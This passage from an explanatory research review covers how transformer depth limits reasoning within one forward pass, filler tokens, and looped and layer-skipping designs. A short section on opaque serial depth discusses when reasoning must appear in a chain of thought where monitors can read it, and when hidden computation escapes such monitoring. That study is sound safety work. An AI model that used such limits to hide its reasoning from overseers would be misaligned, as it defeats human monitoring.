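Chen and colleagues also report that answers with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens are more often correct. They sorted sampled answers to science questions and math contest problems into five groups by this share, then correlated the share with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation over eight model settings and four benchmarks was 0.69, but two of the 32 correlations were negative, and each of the 32 was calculated from only five points.

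This correlation is the opposite of what we would expect if the adaptive-depth claim were true. Models fail more often on hard questions, so if hard questions made more tokens settle late, the groups with the largest shares of late-settling tokens should contain more hard questions and have lower accuracy. One possible explanation is that failed attempts contain more filler, which settles early and would reduce the share of late-settling tokens. Consistent with this, longer answers were less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.59.

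### When one layer needs another's result

Depth can only help with a hard problem if the problem is hard in the right way. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, work out a condition for this in a simplified setting. In-context learning means that a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt. Here the examples are pairs of inputs x and outputs y, the rule is

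y = θ·x + noise,

and the model has to infer the vector θ, which differs from prompt to prompt. Each layer can extract only a few numbers about θ from the examples. The question is whether eight layers that extract one number each do better than one layer that extracts eight.

The answer depends on which values of θ are possible. Suppose the entries of θ are independent and follow normal distributions. Measuring an entry of variance v with noise of variance τ² reduces the uncertainty about it to

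vτ² / (v + τ²),

whatever the measurement shows. With v = 1 and τ² = 0.25, the remaining variance is 0.2 for a high reading and for a low one. No result can change which entry is worth measuring next, so the model may as well choose all eight in advance, and one layer is enough.

Now suppose θ describes a path through a branching tree with eight levels. Each of the 255 branching points has its own entry in θ. Only the eight entries on the path are non-zero, and the sign of each shows whether the path turns left or right. A model with eight layers can start at the top and use each sign to find the next branching point to read. A one-layer model has to select all eight measurements before reading any of the signs.

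It can still measure an equally weighted sum of all the entries on one level, because only one of them is non-zero. But relative to the noise, the signal shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of entries, so it falls to an eighth on a level with 64 entries. Raj and Reddy estimate that, at the noise level they used, this strategy can follow the path for about 2.8 levels, compared with about 5.6 for the step-by-step strategy.

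Small trained models behaved as predicted. When θ was normally distributed, one-layer and multi-layer models did about equally well. On the tree, the deep model beat the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute, but fell short of the step-by-step strategy. They also ran the deep model on one path and inserted the keys it had computed for another. The error grew a lot if the two paths split near the top of the tree and the replacement began in an early layer, but hardly at all if the paths were similar or the replacement began in a late layer. So the information that later layers retrieved depended on what earlier layers had retrieved.

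By this account, layers add something only when the result of one changes what the next retrieves. The sushi question has this structure, because the model has to identify Japan before it can look up the capital. A sum such as 5 + 7 − 4 + 9 has less of this structure, since the model needs the same four numbers whatever the partial results are. It could therefore retrieve them all at once, which would explain why Csordás and colleagues found that they all mattered until the same depth. A contest problem may be hard because it requires an unusual idea, in which case its difficulty level is a poor guide to the number of dependent steps.

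The theory covers only how a model collects information from its prompt, not how it calculates with information already in one place. Most of the experiments use a simplified form of attention. The theory also compares kinds of problems for which depth is useful, so it doesn't predict that a large model, which always runs all its layers, will show its answer in an earlier layer for an easy example than for a hard one of the same kind.

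### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from averaging over tokens. Suppose a written solution has 100 tokens, and 90 of them are routine and settle at layer 30 whatever the problem. The ten that matter settle at layer 40 in an easy problem and 50 in a hard one, but the average over all 100 rises only from 31 to 32. Hu and colleagues average over all the answer tokens of a benchmark, and Csordás and colleagues average the effects at several positions of an answer. Both could miss such a difference, whereas Curth and colleagues look at the one token where the model has to give the answer.

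Writing out the steps can also remove the difference in depth between hard and easy problems. A hard math problem may have a long solution in which each token is no harder to predict than the tokens in an easy problem's solution. The model then uses more tokens on the hard problem but the same depth per token.

The choice of measure also matters. Curth and colleagues repeated the measurements of write size and cosine on their own pretrained models and family stories, and found small, inconsistent differences between easy and hard stories. For longer chains, some middle and later layers wrote slightly more on average over all tokens, but not at the last token, where the model has to answer. In most model families that showed any difference in the cosine, the writes were closer to new information on the easier stories, the opposite of what one would expect. These measures therefore don't reveal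 adaptive depth in pretrained models, even on a well-controlled task. The logit lens detects a change because it shows when the answer becomes readable, which may depend on a small part of a layer's write.

A token that follows almost automatically from the text tends to become readable in earlier layers than one the model has to work out. In some larger models, answers to easy cases of a question also become readable earlier than answers to hard cases, by several layers in networks of 28 to 40. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that a model uses more layers throughout its answer when the problem is hard. Models trained to reason use more computation on a problem mainly by writing more tokens, each of which passes through the same number of layers.

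## How many reasoning steps fit into one forward pass?

Bricken responded to the objection that a transformer can't loop by asking whether one could just add more layers. In theory this works for many problems of limited length, and it can take surprisingly few layers. But on some problems, a model with a fixed number of layers fails once the input is long enough. Trained models also fail much earlier than the theory requires, because a layer can carry out a step only if its weights contain what the step needs.

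### Following a chain of links

A prompt could list the contents of nine boxes in random order. Box A contains the label "B", box B contains "C", and so on up to box I, which contains its own label. The task is to name the box one reaches after following the labels for eight steps from A.

If each layer looks up one link, the model needs eight layers, and a chain of k links needs k layers. Repeated doubling needs far fewer. The model has a residual stream for every box, so it can do a lookup for all of them at once. In every round, the stream for each box fetches the label stored at the box it currently points to. If p_r(x) is the box that x points to after r rounds, then

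p_{r+1}(x) = p_r(p_r(x)).

These are the labels stored for four of the boxes:

| Box | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | E | I |
| B | C | D | F | I |
| C | D | E | G | I |
| E | F | G | I | I |

Before the third round, A points to E, four steps ahead, and E points to I, four steps further. The third round combines the two, so A points to I. Each round doubles the distance, so eight links take three rounds and 1,000 links take ten.

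The extra lookups add no computation, since a transformer runs every layer at every position anyway. But doubling works only if all the links are in the text, at positions that can attend to one another. Ordinary language models meet this condition only in part, because a token can't attend to later tokens and a link may point to a box further down the list. The model must also be able to merge two steps before it has determined whether the chain will pass through them.

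### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

Earlier theoretical work had shown that transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by logic circuits with a fixed number of layers, in which the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Each gate can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on.

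Two useful problems almost certainly lie outside this class. The first is tracking a state through a long series of changes, such as the order of five objects after many swaps. Computer scientists treat this as recognising a regular language, which means checking a string of symbols from left to right with a fixed amount of memory. The second is deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. The argument relies on conjectures that most experts believe but nobody has proved. If they are true, a model with a fixed number of layers will make mistakes on these problems once the input is long enough, however it is trained.

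Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that the depth has to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. For any regular language and strings of n symbols,

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 29 layers for 64 symbols and 77 layers for 262,144. Suitable weights therefore exist for a 32-layer model to handle 64 symbols and for an 80-layer model to handle a quarter of a million. (The introduction to the paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

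For networks, the proof uses doubling. Let B_ℓ(i, j) mean that a route of at most 2^ℓ links leads from i to j. Then B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true for some point k. A network of 128 points needs seven doublings, each of which takes two layers. Another 18 layers prepare the data and read out the result, so 32 layers are enough. However, the description of such a network takes 128² = 16,384 tokens, and the construction needs another 128³, or about 2.1 million, blank tokens as working space. It also needs some attention heads that can read later tokens. So although the proof shows what depth makes possible, it is a poor guide to what a 32-layer language model could do with a map in its prompt.

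Widening a transformer is a poor substitute for adding layers. A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if the width of its residual stream, or the number of blank tokens, grows polynomially with the input length.

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained models with 6 to 24 layers to track the order of five objects, the same kind of task on which Tirosh and colleagues' two-layer transformer failed. They recorded the longest sequence n for which a model with d layers was still at least 95% accurate, using the best of several training runs. The results fit

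d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

Doubling the length requires about five more layers, close to the four in the theory. By this formula, a 24-layer model can track about 310 changes. In six-layer models, each doubling of the width let them track only about seven more changes. These models were trained only on this task, so a language model that has to predict all kinds of text would presumably need more layers.

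Bricken's suggestion is therefore sound for inputs of limited length, including the few levels of nested clauses he mentioned. But depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length isn't enough for every problem. For example, nobody knows how to merge the steps of evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit in this way, and most experts believe it can't be done.

### Texas between Dallas and Austin

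The model can't apply doubling to a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", because the facts it needs are stored in its weights rather than at different positions in the text. Unless it has memorised the two facts in combination, it has to find Texas before it can look up the capital, Austin.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They broke the model's internal activity down into features, each of which is active for a recognisable concept, and graphed which features activate which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the study, the model then predicted "Austin" from "Texas" and an idea labelled "say a capital".

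"Texas" therefore appears partway through the computation, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap of "spider" for "ant" in the J-space experiments provides the same kind of evidence by a different method.

The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypassed Texas. The two cities often appear in the same texts, so the model has probably learned to associate them. Its answer came partly from two lookups in sequence and partly from this shortcut. A correct answer to a two-hop question therefore doesn't prove that the model took two steps.

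Invented facts rule out such shortcuts, because no model has seen them together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports finetuning several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, which is good evidence that they can take two steps without writing anything down. They failed to combine two invented facts.

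### When the first answer comes too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied why models fail at questions whose parts they can answer. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. They excluded a question if the model could still answer it without the song's title or without the word "performer". They then compared questions that a model got right with questions it got wrong even though it knew both facts separately.

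Patchscopes, the method used to read the residual stream, copies the stream from one token into a second prompt, which leads the model to name and describe whatever the copied stream represents. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 9 on average, at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine"). The final answer appeared at around layer 14, at the last token of the prompt. Because the copied stream passes through more layers in the second prompt, an answer may be extractable at an earlier layer than the one where the model computes it in the original prompt.

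When Llama 3 8B got the question wrong, the intermediate answer appeared about three layers later than when it answered correctly, and information moved from the first-hop token to the last token about three layers earlier. The last token may therefore have collected its information before the intermediate answer appeared. The evidence for this timing is uneven. In two of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier in failed cases than in correct ones. The test for whether information had moved was also easier to pass in failed cases, because any change in the generated text counted.

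Biran and colleagues then tried to repair the failures with a method called back-patching. They ran the prompt once and saved the residual stream of one token at a higher layer. Then they ran the prompt again, inserted the saved stream at a lower layer and let the forward pass continue. A stream moved from layer 20 to layer 8 goes through the layers in between a second time.

| Model | Layers | Intermediate answer appears (correct cases) | Intermediate answer appears (failures) | Failures repaired at the first-hop token | Failures repaired at the last token |
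|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures. This count is generous, because a failure counted as repaired if any combination of a higher and a lower layer produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations and one with 80 layers has 3,160, so some of the repairs are probably luck. Biran and colleagues note that the method isn't practical, because nobody knows in advance which combination will work. But the successful combinations were unevenly spread. At the last token of Llama 2 13B, moving a stream from the upper layers to the lower ones worked best, as one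 would expect if the second lookup had started too late.

Curth and colleagues note a tension between the theory, in which depth is a bottleneck, and the evidence that late layers contribute little. Back-patching suggests a way to reconcile the two. Layers have different weights and therefore hold different facts. Suppose only layers 8 to 18 can retrieve John Lennon's spouse, and his name doesn't reach the last token until layer 20. The model still has 12 layers left, but none of them can do the lookup. Skipping them wouldn't change the answer, so an experiment would suggest they contribute little, even though the model failed for lack of later layers that could do the lookup.

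This also makes adding layers a less complete replacement for a loop. A loop sends the intermediate answer back through the layers that hold the facts, while new layers at the top help only if training stores the relevant facts there too. The failure to combine two invented facts might have the same cause, if finetuning stored both in about the same layers, but the experiments described here don't test that.

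### Extra tokens without written reasoning

Putting meaningless text, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer can give a model more computation without letting it write out its reasoning. Each of these filler tokens adds another residual stream that can receive information from the question.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a small study from Redwood Research, found that early models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) did no better when they wrote filler such as "a b c d e" before solving a problem. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned against concluding that larger models would fail too. It showed that small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only with special training examples that divided the problem into parallel parts. Goyal and colleagues trained models with special pause tokens. They found gains on several benchmarks when the tokens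 were present from the start of training, and mixed results when they were added only during finetuning.

Newer models can use filler without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to answer without writing out any steps. These are their accuracies without filler and with helpful filler:

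| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a name, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet all helped to a similar degree, but only if they came after the question. Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason in writing, also benefited from this added text when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on the task of adding two facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations.

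Brauer and colleagues cite two posts by Ryan Greenblatt, from 2025 and 2026, for results on the largest companies' closed models. He found that filler improved the answers of several Gemini and Claude models on questions with several hops. When Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model at the time, couldn't write out the steps, 300 counting tokens raised its accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to only 34%.

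Filler doesn't always help. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that every kind of filler tested helped Qwen3-235B on a task about counting variables, but none helped on an arithmetic task. When the model had to multiply four-digit numbers, Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but names of animals or colours lowered it to almost zero.

Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the filler positions contain. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots and the sum in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model was wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. To test whether the model uses this information, they took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and in one question of each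 pair they replaced only the keys and values at the filler positions with those from the other. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Filler doesn't add layers, however. Attention carries information upward through the layers, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of steps from the question to the answer, whether there are no dots or 500. In the theory, filler tokens are the same as the blank tokens that leave a fixed-depth transformer within TC⁰. They give the model more room to work in parallel. On the chain of equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order through the layers as they did at the answer position without filler.

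The large gain on the equations therefore suggests that DeepSeek V3 had enough layers to solve many of the problems it failed, but couldn't reliably do all the work at the few positions available. This makes accuracy without written steps only a rough measure of how much depth a model has.

### Why a chain of thought adds depth

The tokens in a written reasoning step depend on what the model has just computed, so they can carry a result from a late layer back to the first layer. In an 80-layer model that writes 50 tokens of reasoning, a result can pass through up to 80 × 50 = 4,000 layers in sequence. If the prompt contains 50 dots instead, the limit is still 80 layers, because the dots don't depend on anything the model computes.

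If a model writes "John Lennon" while answering the question about "Imagine", the name goes back in at the first layer and passes through all the layers that hold facts about him. This has a similar effect to back-patching, but nobody has to choose the right layers. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to be far more effective than back-patching for such questions.

When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in writing, the logit lens showed each intermediate value just before the position where the model wrote it down. Across the dots, the values had all appeared in order of depth. In writing, each step could start again from the first layer with the previous result already in the text.

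A token carries little information, so this works well for results like "Texas" or "49", which fit into one or two tokens, but less well for results that would take a paragraph to express.

A few written steps also aren't enough to escape the limits of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model stays within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, whereas the same growth in layers is enough to track a state or find a route. A model that writes down one link at a time could need up to 1,000 steps to follow a chain of 1,000 links, while a sufficiently deep stack could follow it in ten rounds of doubling. But a model can write as many steps as a problem needs without any change to its weights. That fits Hu and colleagues' finding that models trained to reason write more without using more of their depth per token.

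Because long chains of steps have to pass through the text, researchers can look for them there. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, tried to put a number on how much a model can do in between. They count the longest sequence of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, from the input tokens to the next output token. For Gemma 3 12B and a text of T tokens, it is at most

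8,482 + 16 log₂ T,

or 8,754 at the model's maximum text length. Doubling the text adds only 16 operations.

That is about 180 operations for each of the model's 48 layers, so the total does not amount to thousands of reasoning steps. Adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 operations in sequence, even when as many additions as possible happen at the same time. The total is also an upper bound, and the model may do much less sequential computation. It is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting which questions a model can answer without writing out intermediate steps.

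*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety. If a harmful task requires many steps in sequence and a model can do only a few of them internally, the rest must appear in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read them. The argument doesn't cover tasks short enough to fit into one forward pass or tasks the model can split into parallel parts, as the filler experiments show.

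Such hidden steps may still be readable. Brauer and colleagues collected the tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at the filler positions and gave the list to another language model, without the question or the answer. When DeepSeek V3 had correctly added two numerical facts, this second model named both numbers among its top guesses in 82% of cases. They were the two highest-ranked numbers on the list in only 35% of cases. The tasks all had intermediate results that a single number or name can express, and they gave the models no incentive to hide those results.

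## What changes when a model can choose how many layers to use?

An ordinary transformer runs all its layers on every token, so only the amount of useful work they do can vary. Other designs let a network stop early, skip layers or run the same layers several times. These designs make the adaptive-depth claim easier to test, because researchers can count how many layers each token passes through. This count often rises with difficulty on artificial tasks, but the evidence is much weaker for ordinary text.

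### Adaptive computation time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the basic method. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state from each item to the next. Normally it updates the state once per item. With adaptive computation time (ACT), it can update the state several times before moving on, using the same weights each time.

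After update n, a small extra unit reads the state s_n and outputs a halting value between 0 and 1:

h_n = σ(W_h s_n + b_h),

where σ squeezes any number into that range. The network adds up the halting values and stops at the first update N where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01, so a single update is enough if the first value is at least 0.99.

Each update gets a weight equal to its halting value, except the last, which gets the remainder

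R = 1 − (h_1 + … + h_{N−1}).

The weights therefore add up to 1. The network's output is the weighted average of its outputs after each update, and the state it passes on is the same weighted average of its states.

Suppose the output is a single score, positive for "8" and negative for "6", and one token produces these values:

| Update | Halting value | Running total | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
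| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 3 |

The network stops after the third update. The final score is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.2, so the network outputs "8".

Without a penalty for extra updates, the network tends to continue for as long as it can. Graves therefore adds τ(N + R) to the training loss for each token, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, N + R is 3.3. The penalty includes R because small changes in the halting values usually leave N unchanged. If the first value rises from 0.2 to 0.4, N is still 3, but R falls to 0.1 and N + R to 3.1. If it rises to 0.5, the halting values total 1 after two updates, and N + R falls to 2.5.

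In one test, the network had to decide whether a list of up to 64 numbers, each 1 or −1, contained an odd number of ones. Without ACT it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a penalty τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%, and the most successful networks used more updates for longer lists. On a sorting task, ACT cut the error from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks needed about nine times as much computation.

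ACT made little difference to accuracy on Wikipedia text, which the network predicted one character at a time. The network used extra updates at the spaces between words, and even more at commas and full stops. It used no extra updates on random ID numbers, which are hard to predict no matter how much computation the network does. How badly a model predicts a token is therefore a poor guide to how many layers the token should need.

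Graves acknowledged that the results depended heavily on τ. *PonderNet* (2021) changed the training to average the losses of the different outputs instead of the outputs themselves. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), many later designs with shared layers dropped ACT.

### Running one layer many times

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought adaptive computation time (ACT) to transformers. The model has one layer, which it applies repeatedly to all positions at once. Each position has its own halting unit. When a position stops, the model copies that position's state forward unchanged while the others continue.

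Every step uses the same weights, so the model can look up a stored fact at any step and doesn't need the back-patching that helped ordinary transformers answer two-hop questions.

Dehghani and colleagues tested the model on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks based on short stories. With one model trained on all the tasks, the average error was 22.1% for a standard transformer, 0.47% for a Universal Transformer with a fixed number of steps, and 0.29% with ACT. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from reusing the layer. ACT made translation slightly worse.

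The average number of steps rose with difficulty, from 2.3 on questions that required one fact from the story to 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. The stories for the three-fact questions were also much longer, but many positions in them stopped after one or two steps, so length alone can't explain the increase. These are older results from small models in which each position represented a whole sentence.

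A learned stopping rule may fail on problems harder than those in training. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports that a Universal Transformer with ACT barely increased its number of steps when problems required more depth. When deciding whether a route connects two points, it did no better than chance at eight or more links. In the paper's own design, the user sets the number of loops.

Looping itself can help a model solve problems longer than those it was trained on. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares models trained to track a state through inputs of length 2 to 10. An ordinary 12-layer transformer got 38.1% of problems of length 11 to 19 completely right, but none of length 20 to 40. A four-layer looped model of the same width got 35.1% of the problems of length 20 to 40 right. In the paper's comparison of how much computation the models use, the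 number of loops equals the length of the input, so the looped model doesn't have to learn when to stop.

### Leaving early and skipping layers

Early exit keeps an ordinary stack of different layers and adds a rule for leaving it. Under the simplest rule, the model makes a prediction after each layer and stops when it is confident enough. If the confidence threshold is 90% and the top token reaches 95% after layer 12 of 40, the model outputs that token and skips the remaining 28 layers, or 70% of the stack. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) lists CALM (2022) as a system that exits based on confidence. LayerSkip (2024) also skips all layers beyond a certain depth.

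Systems that let a model stop before its last layer rely on predictions often settling early. In a model like GPT-2, where most predictions settle late, an exit rule can't save much computation without changing the output.

Mixture-of-Depths, also from 2024, lets each layer process only a fixed number of tokens. A small router scores the tokens, the layer processes those with the highest scores, and the rest skip it unchanged. A layer that processes 50 of 100 tokens does roughly half its usual work. A token that skips layer 10 can still go through layer 11, unlike one that exits early. The model can move computation from one token to another, but because the total is fixed, a difficult text gets no more computation than an easy one of the same length.

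### What later tokens can read

All these methods have a problem with attention. Suppose "cat" leaves the stack after layer 12, while the next token, "sat", continues to layer 30. "Cat" then has no key or value at layer 30 for "sat" to read.

One solution is to copy the last state of "cat" upward and compute the missing keys and values from it. This takes two matrix multiplications at every skipped attention sublayer. The copied state also lacks everything that layers 13 to 29 would have added, which the matrices at layer 30 may depend on.

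The problem is easier in a looped model, because every loop uses the same matrices. In a Universal Transformer, these matrices can produce keys and values from the copied state at every later step, though the results vary somewhat because the model also adds a signal for the step number. Moosa and colleagues save even the copying in their own looped design, ANIRA. If a token stopped after d* loops, a later token at loop d reads the keys and values from loop

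min(d, d*).

If "cat" stopped after loop 3, "sat" at loop 6 reads the entries "cat" produced in loop 3. The model doesn't have to store any entries for loops that "cat" didn't run, so it saves memory as well as computation.

Lawson and Aitchison (2025), in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, stopped later tokens from attending to a position at the layers it had skipped, which requires no extra computation. Zyphra computes keys and values even for tokens that skip the rest of an attention sublayer, so later tokens can still attend to them at every layer. However, the key-value cache doesn't shrink, and computing the keys and values uses some of the computation that skipping saves.

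### Do models that skip layers save anything?

Lawson and Aitchison let tokens skip the middle layers because pruning experiments had suggested that these were the easiest to do without. In each layer of the first half, a small gate reads the residual stream and outputs a non-negative number. The model adds up these numbers for each token, and once the total reaches 1, the token skips a block of layers in the centre of the stack. In a 12-layer model, a token whose total reaches 1 after three layers skips the next six and goes through only the last three.

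Letting 12-layer models skip layers didn't save computation as hoped. The models were trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text and compared with ordinary transformers of 2 to 12 layers. For the same estimated computation, an ordinary transformer with fewer layers predicted text at least as well. That estimate assumed that hardware could take full advantage of every skipped layer, but in practice the skipping models needed about as much computation as the ordinary ones.

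Pruning results are a poor guide to how much computation a new design can save. A finished 12-layer model may still work without its middle layers, but a model trained with only six layers can learn to use those six well. A skipping method is worthwhile only if it beats that smaller model.

Zyphra's norm-agnostic residual networks, from June 2026, have done better. To keep the growth of the residual stream from weakening later writes, the design stores the stream's length separately and lets each sublayer rotate only its direction. It removes the part of the write that points along the stream, sets the rest to a standard length and scales it by two numbers. The first, α, is a learned constant for the sublayer. The second, m, lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the stream's current direction. The angle of rotation is

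θ = arctan(αm).

The model can calculate this angle before it runs the sublayer, and it skips the sublayer if the angle is below a set fraction of its maximum, arctan(α). If α is 0.5 and m is 0.1, the sublayer would turn the stream by 2.9 degrees out of a possible 26.6. That is 11% of the maximum, so a model with a 20% threshold would skip the sublayer. The model then adds a fixed learned vector in place of the missing output to soften the effect of skipping.

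Even without skipping, the design had a lower loss than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, and its advantage grew between 18 and 40 layers. Zyphra then tested the skipping on a 22-layer model with about 900 million parameters, of which only some are active for each token. Models that skipped more trained on more text, so that all of them used the same total computation:

| Share skipped | Training tokens | Loss | Parameters run per token |
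|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 billion | 2.388 | 156 million |
| 20% | 60.9 billion | 2.388 | 131 million |
| 30% | 68.3 billion | 2.400 | 118 million |
| 40% | 77.9 billion | 2.406 | 106 million |

With 20% skipping, the trained model performed as well as the full one and used 16% fewer parameters per token. This saving is modest, and it requires 22% more training text.

Zyphra also built a version of Mixture-of-Depths with a learned router. With equal amounts of training text and 40% skipping, its loss was 0.106 higher than that of the norm-agnostic model without skipping. The norm-agnostic model's own loss was 0.039 higher with skipping than without. About 0.019 of the router model's gap was present without skipping, so the comparison partly reflects the norm-agnostic model's better residual stream. Zyphra says Mixture-of-Depths isn't widely used in open-weight production models because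 skipping usually makes a model worse.

In the norm-agnostic model, some tokens went through only a few layers and others through nearly all of them. Zyphra interprets this as the model using more computation on more complex tokens, but the variation alone doesn't show that complex tokens get more layers.

### A looped language model with up to 132 layers

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. The model has only eight distinct layers. The first two process the input, the next four form a block that runs repeatedly, and the last two produce the prediction. With r loops, a token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers.

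The block starts from a random state and receives the processed input again in every loop. This is meant to make the final state depend on the input and not on the random start. During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random for each sequence, so the model learned to give useful predictions at many different loop counts.

| Loops | Layers run | SciQ (science questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
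|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

After eight loops, accuracy on SciQ was almost at its best, while accuracy on MMLU was still close to the 25% expected from guessing. Easy tasks seem to need fewer loops, but most of the gains on these tests came within the first 16 loops.

To measure the effect of looping, Geiping and colleagues trained a model with the same number of parameters and no loops. After 180 billion tokens, it solved about 2% of the GSM8K math problems with written reasoning, while the looped model solved 9 to 10%, depending on how the answers were graded. But the looped model used more computation per token because of its loops. The researchers estimate that training it took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

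OLMo 2 32B, an open model, offers a rough comparison at that amount of compute and the same number of training tokens. On GSM8K with written reasoning, the looped model did somewhat better, scoring 33 to 35% against OLMo's 27 to 32%. On MMLU, it scored only 31.4%, against OLMo's 59.5%. The two models had different training data, but the pattern makes sense because looping adds steps of computation without adding parameters to store facts.

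The looped model can also choose its depth for each token without being trained to. It compares the predictions after two successive loops and stops when the KL divergence between them falls below 0.0005. On MMLU questions, it stopped earlier on high school mathematics than on logical fallacies or moral scenarios, which doesn't match most people's idea of difficulty. The rule detects when a prediction has stopped changing, which can happen because the model has solved the problem or because further loops don't help.

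### Does the number of loops follow difficulty?

Moosa and colleagues built ANIRA to answer this question, using tasks whose difficulty they could set exactly. One version, ANIRA-E, chooses the number of loops for each token before the loops begin, while the other, ANIRA-O, decides after every loop whether to continue.

ANIRA-O treats a halting value as the chance of stopping now if the token hasn't stopped already. With the values from the ACT example, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of having stopped is 0.2 after one loop and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two. At inference, the model stops once this chance reaches 0.5, so it would stop after two loops, whereas ACT would need three updates. It then uses its current state without averaging in earlier ones.

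Both versions used more loops on harder problems, including arithmetic expressions with more operations and larger networks of connected points. The researchers never told the models how difficult a problem was. In training, the models first used nearly all the available loops, then learned to use fewer without losing accuracy.

The two versions' loop counts reflected different kinds of difficulty. On the network task, ANIRA-E mostly gave more loops to points with many outgoing links, a property available in advance. The number of loops in ANIRA-O was more closely related to how far a step-by-step search of the network would have gone.

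The models could choose a suitable depth, but they seem to have learned a separate solution for each input size rather than a general method. On a collection of 23 standard algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, they used more loops for larger inputs, but accuracy fell sharply for sizes that weren't in the training data, even those between two sizes that the models had trained on.

The link with difficulty disappeared on math problems in ordinary language. Moosa and colleagues added both mechanisms to a Llama model that other researchers had converted to use loops, and trained each version on about 5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They tested the models on GSM-Symbolic, which makes school math problems harder by adding one or two clauses:

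| Problems | Accuracy with 8 loops | ANIRA-E: accuracy | ANIRA-E: average loops | ANIRA-O: accuracy | ANIRA-O: average loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.3% | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
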